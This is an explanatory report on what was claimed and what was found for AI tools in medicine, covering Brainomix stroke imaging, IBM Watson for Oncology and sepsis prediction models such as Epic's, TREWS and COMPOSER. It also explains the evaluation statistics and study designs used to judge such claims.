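# Promised Benefits of AI in Medicine and Development: What Was Claimed and What Happened

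## What counts as a promised benefit, and how can it be checked?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine and international development mostly means software that learns patterns from data and applies them to people. It can read scans, estimate who is about to fall ill, identify poor villages in satellite images, or write advice for nurses or farmers. Companies, researchers and governments have promised benefits including better cancer treatment, fewer deaths from sepsis, new drugs, and aid that reaches the poorest. A benefit claim is a statement that a named system, or kind of system, will produce a specific benefit for a specific group of people, ideally by a specific date.

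One such claim came in December 2022, when the Department of Health and Social Care credited Brainomix's brain-scan software with tripling the share of stroke patients in England who recovered with no or only slight disability, from 16% to 48%, as Computer Weekly reported. The figures came from an early-stage analysis of more than 111,000 suspected stroke patients, according to AFP's *AI-powered technology sees big improvements in stroke treatment* (2022). The Department of Health and Social Care's *Interpreting brain scans with AI to improve outcomes for stroke patients* repeats them and reports that all 107 stroke units in England now have the technology. NR Times' *NHS AI tool will help 50% of stroke patients recover* (2025) presented them as a forecast for everyone in England who has a stroke.

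Later evidence shows a much smaller difference. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025) covers 26 hospitals that had introduced the software. Of the patients whose scans went through it, 47.1% left hospital with a good outcome, against 45.6% of those whose scans did not. In both groups, 10.5% of patients died in hospital. The department did not define which patients its percentages covered, so the two pairs of figures are not strictly comparable, but a difference of 1.5 percentage points is hard to reconcile with a tripling.

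Checking a claim like this requires knowing who made it, what benefit they promised, for whom, by when, and compared with what. The stroke claim does well on the first three. It came from a government department describing a project that had received public money, and it named a benefit (recovery with little or no disability) and a group of people. It needed no date because it described something that had supposedly already happened. Many claims about the future also have no date, so nobody can show that the promised benefit is overdue.

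The hardest part of checking a benefit is the comparison. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, tells evaluators to describe the comparison group clearly and to document what "business as usual" consists of before the AI is introduced. The alternative to an AI product is seldom nothing. It might be a simpler chatbot, a human teacher or a paper form, as the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) points out. A tool that is better than nothing may still be worse than a teacher.

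### From a correct output to a better outcome

For an AI tool to make someone better off, its output must be correct, and somebody with the power to act must see it and make a different decision because of it. The resulting treatment, or payment in an aid programme, must also be effective. An outcome is what then happens to the people the tool was meant to help, such as whether they die or fall ill, what they earn and what they learn. Anything measured earlier, such as a correct diagnosis, a faster prescription or a better-written note, is a process measure.

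Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, proposed six levels for judging a medical scan: the technical quality of the image, the accuracy of the reading, the effect on the doctor's thinking, the effect on the treatment plan, the effect on the patient, and the costs and benefits to society. They argued that success at each lower level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, apply the same levels to AI. A model's accuracy when tested alone belongs to the second level, a comparison of radiologists with and without the model to the third, and survival or quality of life to the fifth. The Center for Global Development has a four-level version for poorer countries, which covers whether the model performs, whether people keep using the product, whether it changes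 what they think and do, and whether their lives improve.

The stroke study shows how a chain like this can break early. After the 26 hospitals had installed the software, staff still read the scans of 46% of patients without it. Nagaratnam and colleagues had no data on the reasons, but they suspected that in some hospitals somebody had to send the scans to the software by hand. Even when staff do see a correct output, it changes nothing if they had already reached the same view. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* says that what matters is how accurately a test finds the cases where treatment should change and how well the new treatment works. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the example of a test that is 99% accurate but may do nothing for patients because no effective treatment exists.

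Even a good treatment changes the average outcome little when few patients can have it. Thrombectomy, in which a doctor pulls the clot out of a brain artery through a catheter, is very effective for suitable patients. In the English hospitals, 5.9% of patients whose scans the software processed had the procedure, compared with 3.4% of other patients.

### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and AUROC

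Most published results about medical AI concern the first step, the correct output, and nearly all of them are reported using four statistics. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the condition it looks for. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, is also 90%.

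| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alert | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The tool finds 90 of the 100 ill people and raises 990 false alerts. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true cases, is 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%. A nurse who answers every alert will find nothing wrong eleven times out of twelve. The maker could still truthfully call the tool 90% accurate, since it is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 people. (A program that never raised an alert would be right about 9,900 of them.)

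The low figure comes from the rarity of the illness. In general

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of people who are ill. If 10% of the 10,000 were ill instead of 1%, the same tool would give 900 true alerts and 900 false ones, and its positive predictive value would be 50%. Sensitivity and specificity hold roughly steady across such changes, although *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* adds that in practice they can shift somewhat too. So a tool that serves well in a specialist clinic, where many patients have the disease, may swamp a general practice with false alarms.

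Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score triggers an alert. A lower cut-off catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a model's performance without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the invented example, pairing each of the 100 ill people with each of the 9,900 well people gives 990,000 pairs. An AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the ill person has the higher score in 940,500 of them.

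The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can stay high even when the model's probabilities are dangerously wrong. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors who followed the new numbers would advise even women at extremely high risk against the more extensive operation. The researchers write that there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful.

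A tool's usefulness depends on how much harm its mistakes do. Doctors who use ADNEX often operate extensively when the estimated risk reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer properly treated. Clinicians whom the researchers consulted in different countries would put the cut-off anywhere from 5% to 40%, which means accepting up to nineteen unnecessary operations at the lowest cut-off and one and a half at the highest. The invented tool raises eleven false alerts for each true one, so if every alert led to surgery, it would do more harm than good by the nine-to-one standard. It might be well worth using if an alert led only to a second blood test.

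### What each kind of study can show

The weakest design is the retrospective test, in which researchers run the model on old records where they already know the answer and count how often it was right. If the records come from the same population as the training data, the test is an internal validation, and it can establish the four statistics for people like those in that data. A retrospective test doesn't change anyone's care, so it can't test the rest of the chain.

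External validation repeats the test on people from another place, period or setting. Performance usually drops a little and occasionally drops a lot. The review *Radiology artificial intelligence* could compare internal with external results in 77 imaging studies, and found an average fall of 6%, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The average is therefore a poor guide for a hospital buying one model for one site. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, which pooled 29 studies of software that diagnoses lupus, gives a sensitivity of 0.92 for the studies with internal validation only and 0.90 for the nine with external validation, but the range to expect in a new setting runs from 0.32 to 0.99.

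A before-and-after comparison examines a tool in real care by measuring something before its introduction and again afterwards. Researchers may credit the tool with a change that would have happened anyway. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* gives the example of a care service for older people, whose hospital use fell after they joined. Some may have joined just after a health crisis and then returned to their usual state, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Background trends can also mislead researchers when they compare whole hospitals before and after a tool's introduction. The thrombectomy rate doubled in the 26 English hospitals, from 2.3% to 4.6% of stroke patients, but it also rose in the other 81, from 1.6% to 2.6%.

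The comparison group makes this a controlled before-and-after study, so researchers can subtract the rise at the comparison hospitals from the rise at the 26 hospitals in the project: (4.6 − 2.3) − (2.6 − 1.6) = 1.3 percentage points. This smaller figure could still be too low, because 69% of the comparison hospitals had adopted stroke AI on their own by the end of the period, which would hide some of its effect. It could also be too high, since the 26 hospitals were not chosen at random and the attention that came with the project may have improved care by itself. Four of the paper's authors are Brainomix employees with share options, though the paper describes the people who ran the analyses as independent of the company.

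A randomised trial removes most of these doubts by assigning the tool at random. The two groups are then similar on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the tool. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* describes trials of diagnostic tools that randomly assign patients to one test or another, treat them according to the result, and compare their outcomes. Such a trial tests the whole process from test to outcome, but a disappointing result doesn't show which step failed. According to the UK government guidance, software is well suited to randomised trials because its owner can control who has access and when.

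Some trials have to randomise groups of patients rather than individuals. A clinician who has used an AI assistant with some patients, for example, cannot unlearn its advice when treating others. For that reason, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised clinicians in the Kenyan trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial found better notes and treatment plans but no significant change in treatment failure. A cluster-randomised trial like this needs more patients than one that randomises individuals, because patients who share a clinician or a ward tend to resemble one another. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients in each group and ρ measures how alike they are. With 20 patients to a ward and a ρ of 0.05, the trial needs nearly twice as many patients.

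A non-inferiority trial suits claims that a new method is just as good as the old one and takes less work. An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one, so it cannot prove that two methods are equally good or safe. In a non-inferiority trial, the researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new method may be. If the old method finds 60 cancers in a given group and the margin is 6, the new one passes only if the whole range of values compatible with the data lies above 54.

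A study's design is separate from the step of the chain it measures. For example, a randomised trial that measures only how quickly doctors open an alert provides strong evidence about that process but hardly any about patient outcomes.

### Five verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | Good evidence shows that the promised good reached the promised people, by the promised date if there was one. |
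| Partly kept | The good was smaller than promised, reached fewer people, or was only one of several that the claim named. |
| Late | The date has passed, and the good came afterwards or work towards it goes on. |
| Not kept | A fair test did not find the promised good, or its promoters gave up. |
| Never tested | Nobody has published a study that could settle the matter. |

A verdict applies to the claim as its makers worded it, so a promise can be broken even if the tool is useful. An improvement in a process, such as faster treatment, does not count towards a claim about outcomes. The stroke claim was partly kept, because it promised faster treatment as well as better recovery. Patients who needed a transfer for thrombectomy left the first hospital after a median of 128 minutes when staff used the software, compared with 192 minutes when they did not. After researchers adjusted for differences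 between patients, the odds of a good outcome were 16% higher with the software. Even if the software caused that increase, the benefit is far smaller than the threefold one claimed.

Well-known failures are a biased sample, because news outlets report the collapse of a heavily advertised product but not a tool that quietly works. Published studies lean toward success, and only 45% of the 421 papers that Antonissen and colleagues added in their latest survey of radiology AI were independent of the vendor. The successes below therefore get the same scrutiny as the failures, and both are supplemented with counts of whole fields, in which researchers list every product before they look at how any of them fared. The radiology survey, one such count, found that of 173 products on the European market in March 2023, 34% had no peer-reviewed evidence and 31% had evidence of anything beyond technical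 performance and accuracy. Such counts can miss evidence, since European law makes manufacturers supply clinical evidence that the public cannot see, and some of the products without a paper may have passed unpublished tests.

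## Did IBM's Watson for Oncology improve cancer treatment?

Few medical AI products have been advertised as heavily as Watson, the IBM computer system that beat human champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then turned to cancer and worked with two hospitals on separate products. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold around the world. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston used Watson to build its own system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, and shelved it after more than three years.

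### What the partners promised

The New York project came first. *IBM Corporation Watson Computer to Assist Oncologists* (2012), BioSpace's version of the 22 March announcement, promised a tool that would help "doctors everywhere" choose treatments for individual patients. In the version on Memorial Sloan Kettering's website, Mark Kris, one of the doctors leading the work, predicted that it would "profoundly enhance cancer care" by spreading new research faster. He pointed out that 85% of cancer patients are treated outside specialist centres, where new methods can take years to arrive. The partners planned a pilot for late 2012 and wider distribution for late 2013, but they did not say when care would improve or how they would measure the improvement.

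In early 2013, a second announcement, Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, introduced the first commercial version, for lung cancer. According to the announcement, Watson could sift through 1.5 million patient records, including outcomes, in seconds.

On 18 October 2013, MD Anderson (2013) announced that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer". Its Watson-based system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, would start with leukaemia, help doctors plan treatment and spot adverse events, and automatically match patients to clinical trials. A month later, the hospital wrote in *The future of cancer treatment and research* (MD Anderson, 2013) that it hoped to use the system eventually in all its clinics.

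### The audit of the MD Anderson project

By February 2017 the Houston project had stopped, and the University of Texas, which includes MD Anderson, had audited it. *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (The Cancer Letter, 2017) put the spending at $62.1 million and reported that the hospital had skirted the university's procurement rules. Most of the agreements with IBM and the consultancy PwC had not gone through a competitive process, according to an account on the news site MacSurfer. The project had also bypassed the hospital's normal approval process for information technology, according to a passage quoted in Databahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson*.

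The auditors only repeated what hospital staff had told them about the technology. In a passage that Selanikio quotes in *The Shaming of Watson*, the auditors wrote that pilot tests on lung cancer had reached "an accuracy of prediction near 90 percent", but that the system needed significant updating before anyone could test it further. Selanikio thinks Watson was blamed for bad contracting. Louisa Roberts of IBM similarly told BioWorld that the audit "was not an assessment of the technology". That is a fair description, but it also means the audit is not evidence for the 90% figure.

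Lynda Chin, who led the project, told the medical news outlet STAT that Watson had trouble with the abbreviations, shorthand and mistakes in medical records. She said it also had too few patients to learn from, since even 10,000 people with lung cancer become small groups once researchers divide them by how they respond to treatment. Scientific American republished STAT's September 2017 investigation as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. MD Anderson did not keep its promise, because the hospital gave up on the system before it reached the clinics.

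### How Watson for Oncology chose a treatment

IBM told STAT that Chin's work was separate from Watson for Oncology. To use Watson for Oncology, a nurse or doctor entered the patient's details or checked those the software had extracted from the medical record. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) describes a breast cancer module with 270 possible attributes, including other illnesses, genetic profile, earlier treatment and organ function. The software used the attributes relevant to the case to sort treatments into recommended (green), for consideration (amber) and not recommended (red). It then searched journals and guidelines for evidence to display beside each option.

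Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided which details Watson used to sort patients and what treatment each kind of patient should receive. STAT's reporters watched three of them work with five IBM engineers to decide what Watson should recommend when bladder cancer persists after six rounds of chemotherapy, a situation with very little evidence. Watson's recommendations did not come from the literature it displayed, so that literature could fail to support them. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, sometimes saw Watson recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, while citing a study of patients whose cancer had.

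The training cases were largely invented. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) draws on slides that Andrew Norden, deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, presented inside the company in June and July 2017. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors made up "synthetic" patients and trained the system on them. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the developers had started with real records, but that invented cases could keep up with changes in standards of care that old records didn't reflect.

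That is a reasonable defence of the method, and a tool built this way could still have brought a leading hospital's judgement to other places, as Kris promised in 2012. It could not learn which treatments kept patients alive, because nobody trained it on outcomes. IBM's public descriptions did not make this clear. As late as 2018, John Kelly, a senior vice president, told an audience that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results".

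### How often Watson matched the doctors

IBM's main evidence for the product was concordance, the share of cases in which Watson's recommendation matched the experts' choice. The best-known figures come from Manipal Hospitals in India, where researchers compared Watson's recommendations with those of the tumour board, a group of specialists who decide on treatment together. In December 2016 IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* reported agreement in 90% of breast cancer cases. (The 90% in the Houston audit concerned the other product.) Agreement with the board's original decisions had been only 73%, and it rose when the board reviewed old cases. According to The Hospitalist, the board reviewed only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so the figure could only go up. Some of the rise may still be real, since treatment had changed in the meantime.

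For other cancers at Manipal, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports agreement of 96.4% for lung, 81.0% for colon and 92.7% for rectal cancer. Agreement was often lower elsewhere. A hospital in Denmark found agreement of about 33% and decided not to buy the system. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports 54.5% agreement for 235 patients with stomach cancer in Qingdao, China.

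Watson's rate of agreement with doctors depends heavily on what counts as a match. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies and reported an overall rate of 81.5%, counting a match whenever the doctors' choice was green or amber. Seven of the studies gave a full breakdown, covering 1,738 cases. The doctors' choice was green in 55% of them, amber in 29% and red in 10%, and Watson did not offer it at all in the other 6%. Counting only green as a match lowers the rate in these cases from 84% to 55%. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 studies, 23 of them on Watson, and found rates from 49% to 91% for bowel cancer alone.

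Many mismatches reflected differences in the available drugs more than the quality of anyone's judgement. Of the 107 patients in Qingdao whose treatment did not match, 55 had received S-1 plus oxaliplatin, a drug combination commonly used in China that Watson did not offer. Adding it to Watson's list would have raised agreement from 54.5% to 77.9%. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* found the same problem in lung cancer, where 28 patients counted as mismatches because they took drugs approved in China but not in the United States.

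### Why agreement cannot show a benefit

An adviser can improve a patient's treatment only by changing it. Averaged over all patients,

gain per patient = share of patients whose treatment changes × average effect of the change.

If Watson agrees with the doctors in 93 cases out of 100, it can change the treatment of at most seven patients. With perfect agreement, the best possible score in a concordance study, it would change no one's treatment. Concordance therefore limits how many patients' treatment Watson can change, but it doesn't measure whether those changes help or harm patients.

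Suwanvecho and colleagues, who included IBM employees, studied who was right when Watson and the doctors differed at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. They asked a panel of the hospital's cancer specialists to rate Watson's recommended ("green") option alongside the treatment the patient had actually received, without telling them which was which.

| Panel's view of the pair | Pairs |
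|---|---|
| Identical, so not reviewed | 166 |
| Both acceptable | 53 |
| Only Watson's option unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the doctors' choice unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |
| Total | 313 |

The panel rejected Watson's option in 75 pairs and the doctors' choice in 47. It judged by the hospital's own practice, which gave the doctors an advantage, but it still found many disagreements in which the doctors were the ones at fault. It also rejected both options in 28 of the 147 pairs it reviewed. In one case of rectal cancer, both treatments were out of date. Nobody checked the 166 identical pairs for the same fault, and all of them would count as successes in a concordance study.

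A system that usually agrees with specialists would be more useful in hospitals that have none. Nan Chen, who managed Bumrungrad's Watson programme, told STAT that a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. This is the most plausible case for a large benefit, and it is close to what Kris had promised. But the evidence is Chen's account, and Chen's company was the majority owner of the Mongolian hospital.

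Other researchers measured how often Watson changed a decision. In *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, the Manipal tumour board made its decision, looked at Watson's advice and then decided again. Chief Healthcare Executive reported that the board changed its decision in about 14% of cases, most often because Watson had shown it a newer treatment. A breast cancer study covered by Oehring and colleagues found changes in only 5%. Both figures come closer to measuring benefit than concordance does, but they don't show whether patients did better.

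### What IBM knew, and what it replied

STAT's first investigation found no independent study of whether Watson for Oncology worked, and no clinical trial. Norden, who had just left IBM, told the reporters that a trial was unnecessary and asked whether anyone had ever run one on parachutes for paratroopers. The comparison is poor because a parachute's effect is large enough to see without statistics, whereas an adviser that usually repeats the doctors' own choice can have only a small average effect, which is hard to detect without a trial.

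Norden's internal slides, which STAT obtained the following year, were much more critical. They described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely" and warned that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best". They also listed unsafe recommendations. In one case, Watson proposed a combination that included bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug's label warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering believed this was a system test and not a real patient, and the slides did not mention harm to anyone.

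IBM told Fortune (2018) that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation". It cited 11 software releases in the past year and, in a statement reported by Healthcare Dive, 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. Those figures show that the product had spread widely and that IBM was still revising it, but they don't measure whether patients did better.

### The one comparison of survival

Tian and colleagues did look at survival, and their result seems impressive. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's green or amber options lived for an average of 30.0 months, against 16.4 months for the rest. After adjustment for cancer stage and two features of the tumour, the first group's death rate was still about 37% of the second's.

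However, Watson did not influence any of these patients' care, because doctors entered the cases into the software after the tumour board had chosen the treatments. The study therefore compares patients whose treatment matched Watson's recommendations with patients whose treatment did not, rather than care with and without Watson. Before treatment, 21% of the matching group had stage I or II cancer, compared with 8% of the others. Adjusting for four broad stages does not remove differences within a stage. Treatment differences are also unlikely to explain such a large gap, because about half of the mismatched patients received S-1 plus oxaliplatin, which the researchers regard as a reasonable alternative to a combination that Watson offered.

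IBM and its partners had aimed to make Watson for Oncology widely available in late 2013, but commercial use began in 2015. No published study compared the outcomes of patients treated with and without Watson's advice, so the promise of better cancer care was never tested. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

### Assistants built on large language models

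Large language models (LLMs) can read a patient's notes directly, which avoids some of the difficulties Chin described. In May 2025 Microsoft announced a set of LLM-based agents that gather and summarise records for tumour boards, and promoted them largely as a way to save specialists' time. Other LLM-based systems are meant to help with the treatment decision itself. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making in oncology* (2025), Ferber and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to medical databases and to software that reads scans and tissue slides. On 20 realistic patient cases, the system reached the correct conclusion 91% of the time and cited guidelines accurately 76% of the time.

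That is a better test than matching one hospital's habits, but it still compares software with expert opinion on cases where no patient's treatment depended on the result. Much of the published evidence on such assistants is of this kind. Outcome trials of LLM tools are possible, as the Kenyan trial in primary care showed, but in cancer they would have to be very large. If an assistant changed 14% of treatment plans, as Watson did at Manipal, and each change cut the patient's risk of dying within five years from 50% to 40%, the risk across all patients would fall by only 1.4 percentage points. A conventional trial would need about 20,000 patients in each group to detect that reliably.

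Researchers could randomise fewer patients by running the assistant on every patient and randomising only those for whom its recommendation differs from the tumour board's, provided that the doctors consider both options acceptable. The expected difference among those patients is the full 10 points, so fewer than 400 in each group would be enough. Finding them would require screening about 5,500 patients, or more if doctors ruled out some of the options.

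## Have automated sepsis alerts saved lives?

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors try to treat it early with antibiotics and fluids, but the first signs, such as a fever, a fast pulse or confusion, have many other causes. Software that continuously monitors every patient's record might detect the pattern before a busy nurse or doctor does. In July 2022 Johns Hopkins University announced that patients were 20% less likely to die of sepsis because of such a system.

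*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. If 10% of patients with sepsis would otherwise die, treating all of them an hour sooner would lower mortality to about 9.6%, or four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Such estimates come mostly from comparing patients whom doctors happened to treat sooner or later, so this is only a rough guide for judging claims of much larger effects.

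### How an alert works

The best-known sepsis model belongs to Epic Systems, a leading supplier of hospital record software. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the current version works. Every 15 minutes, it uses 66 features from a patient's record, including age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and medication, to produce a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Each hospital sets its own threshold, and when a patient's score crosses it, staff receive a message prompting them to consider treatment. They then have to examine the patient, decide whether the alert is right and order any drugs.

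### The Michigan test of Epic's model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. They counted a stay as flagged if the model's score reached 6.

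| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, 843 had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff would have had to check eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

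Most of the 843 patients did not need the alert, because doctors gave them antibiotics on time anyway. Only 183 did not get them on time, or one for every 38 flagged stays. Epic cited the same number in its defence, telling Healthcare IT News that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". Epic's point is fair, but the likely benefit is small. If a tenth of the 183 would have died, and alerts had brought treatment forward by two hours, the 4% estimate implies one or two lives saved.

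Later tests of the original model elsewhere gave similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covered 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, with 2.3 million patients. Three of those studies, with 922,754 patients, tested the sepsis model and gave a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Results at single hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72, still below Epic's range.

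### Who counts as having sepsis

Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, while the Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Billing practices vary between hospitals and departments, so the predictions of a model trained on billing data partly reflect those practices.

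Timing causes a more serious problem. Epic counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work, and the model also used antibiotics as one of its inputs. When a doctor who already suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the model appears to have predicted the diagnosis. Dutta and colleagues report that when Kamran and colleagues measured this effect by excluding every score that came after treatment began, the original model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance.

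Every definition has this problem to some degree. Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research, requires signs of organ failure and orders for both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. It therefore excludes patients whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated, so those cases can't be counted as misses by either the staff or the model. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. They found 5,832 cases with Sepsis-3, 3,881 with the definition used for public health surveillance, and 2,366 with one based on hospital quality rules. Epic's newer model had an AUROC of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively.

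### The revised model

Epic released that newer version in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own patients' data, and it ranks patients by sepsis risk much better than the old version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions, since its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis were counted. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they removed scores that followed orders for cultures or antibiotics. It did fall, to 0.75, when they removed scores that followed a blood test for lactate, which doctors often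 order when they suspect sepsis.

Epic told TechTarget that the studies in the 2026 review by Patel and colleagues mostly concerned first-generation models. That is correct, and all of the review's sepsis results come from the original version. But hospitals were slow to switch. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 still ran the old one.

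The new version still produces many false alarms. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, its positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. The threshold needed to do this ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or send its staff too many alerts.

### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive many false alarms start to ignore true ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first patient with COVID-19, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses reported receiving too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

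The usual statistics understate the burden of false alerts because they count each hospital stay once, while the model issues a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's new model both ways at three hospitals around Boston. When they counted each stay once, the model raised six false alerts for each true one and had an AUROC of 0.86. When they repeatedly checked whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, it raised 24 false alerts for each true one and had an AUROC of 0.62. Tuttle and colleagues used the general version of the model, and Wong and colleagues found smaller drops with locally trained versions.

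Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. In the Boston data, muting them for eight hours reduced the AUROC to 0.53. The researchers suggest that patients who develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and that the muting then blocks the later, correct alert.

Duke University took another approach with its model, Sepsis Watch, which sends its results to specialist nurses, who contact the treating doctor. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, found an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960 at four emergency departments outside Duke. They measured the model's accuracy but did not examine whether patients did better.

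### Studies that report fewer deaths

The Johns Hopkins announcement concerned TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which ran at five hospitals. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

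Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so it compares patients who got a quick response with those who got a slow one or none. It provides little evidence about what would have happened without TREWS. Doctors may confirm an alert quickly when the signs are clear and the infection is easy to treat, and the researchers could adjust only for recorded differences. The effect is also surprisingly large. In a companion paper, Henry, Adams and colleagues found that prompt confirmation was associated with antibiotic orders 1.85 hours earlier. At 4% an hour, that would explain a reduction of about 7%.

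At the University of California San Diego, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared deaths before and after two emergency departments introduced their model, COMPOSER, in December 2022. Among 6,217 patients with sepsis, in-hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend, a relative fall of 17%, though the data were compatible with a fall of anywhere from 0.3 to 3.5 points. The comparison used almost two years of data from before the launch, all during the pandemic, and only five months from after it.

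Any study that counts deaths only among patients with sepsis can also show a lower death rate when an alert has saved nobody, because the alert may lead staff to find more mild cases. Suppose a hospital identifies 1,000 patients with sepsis a year, and 100 of them die. An alert then prompts staff to test more people, and they find another 250 patients with mild sepsis, five of whom die. The death rate falls from 10% to 8.4%. Dutta and colleagues raise this objection to a before-and-after study of Epic's original model. In that study, Cull and colleagues identified sepsis cases from billing codes and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis.

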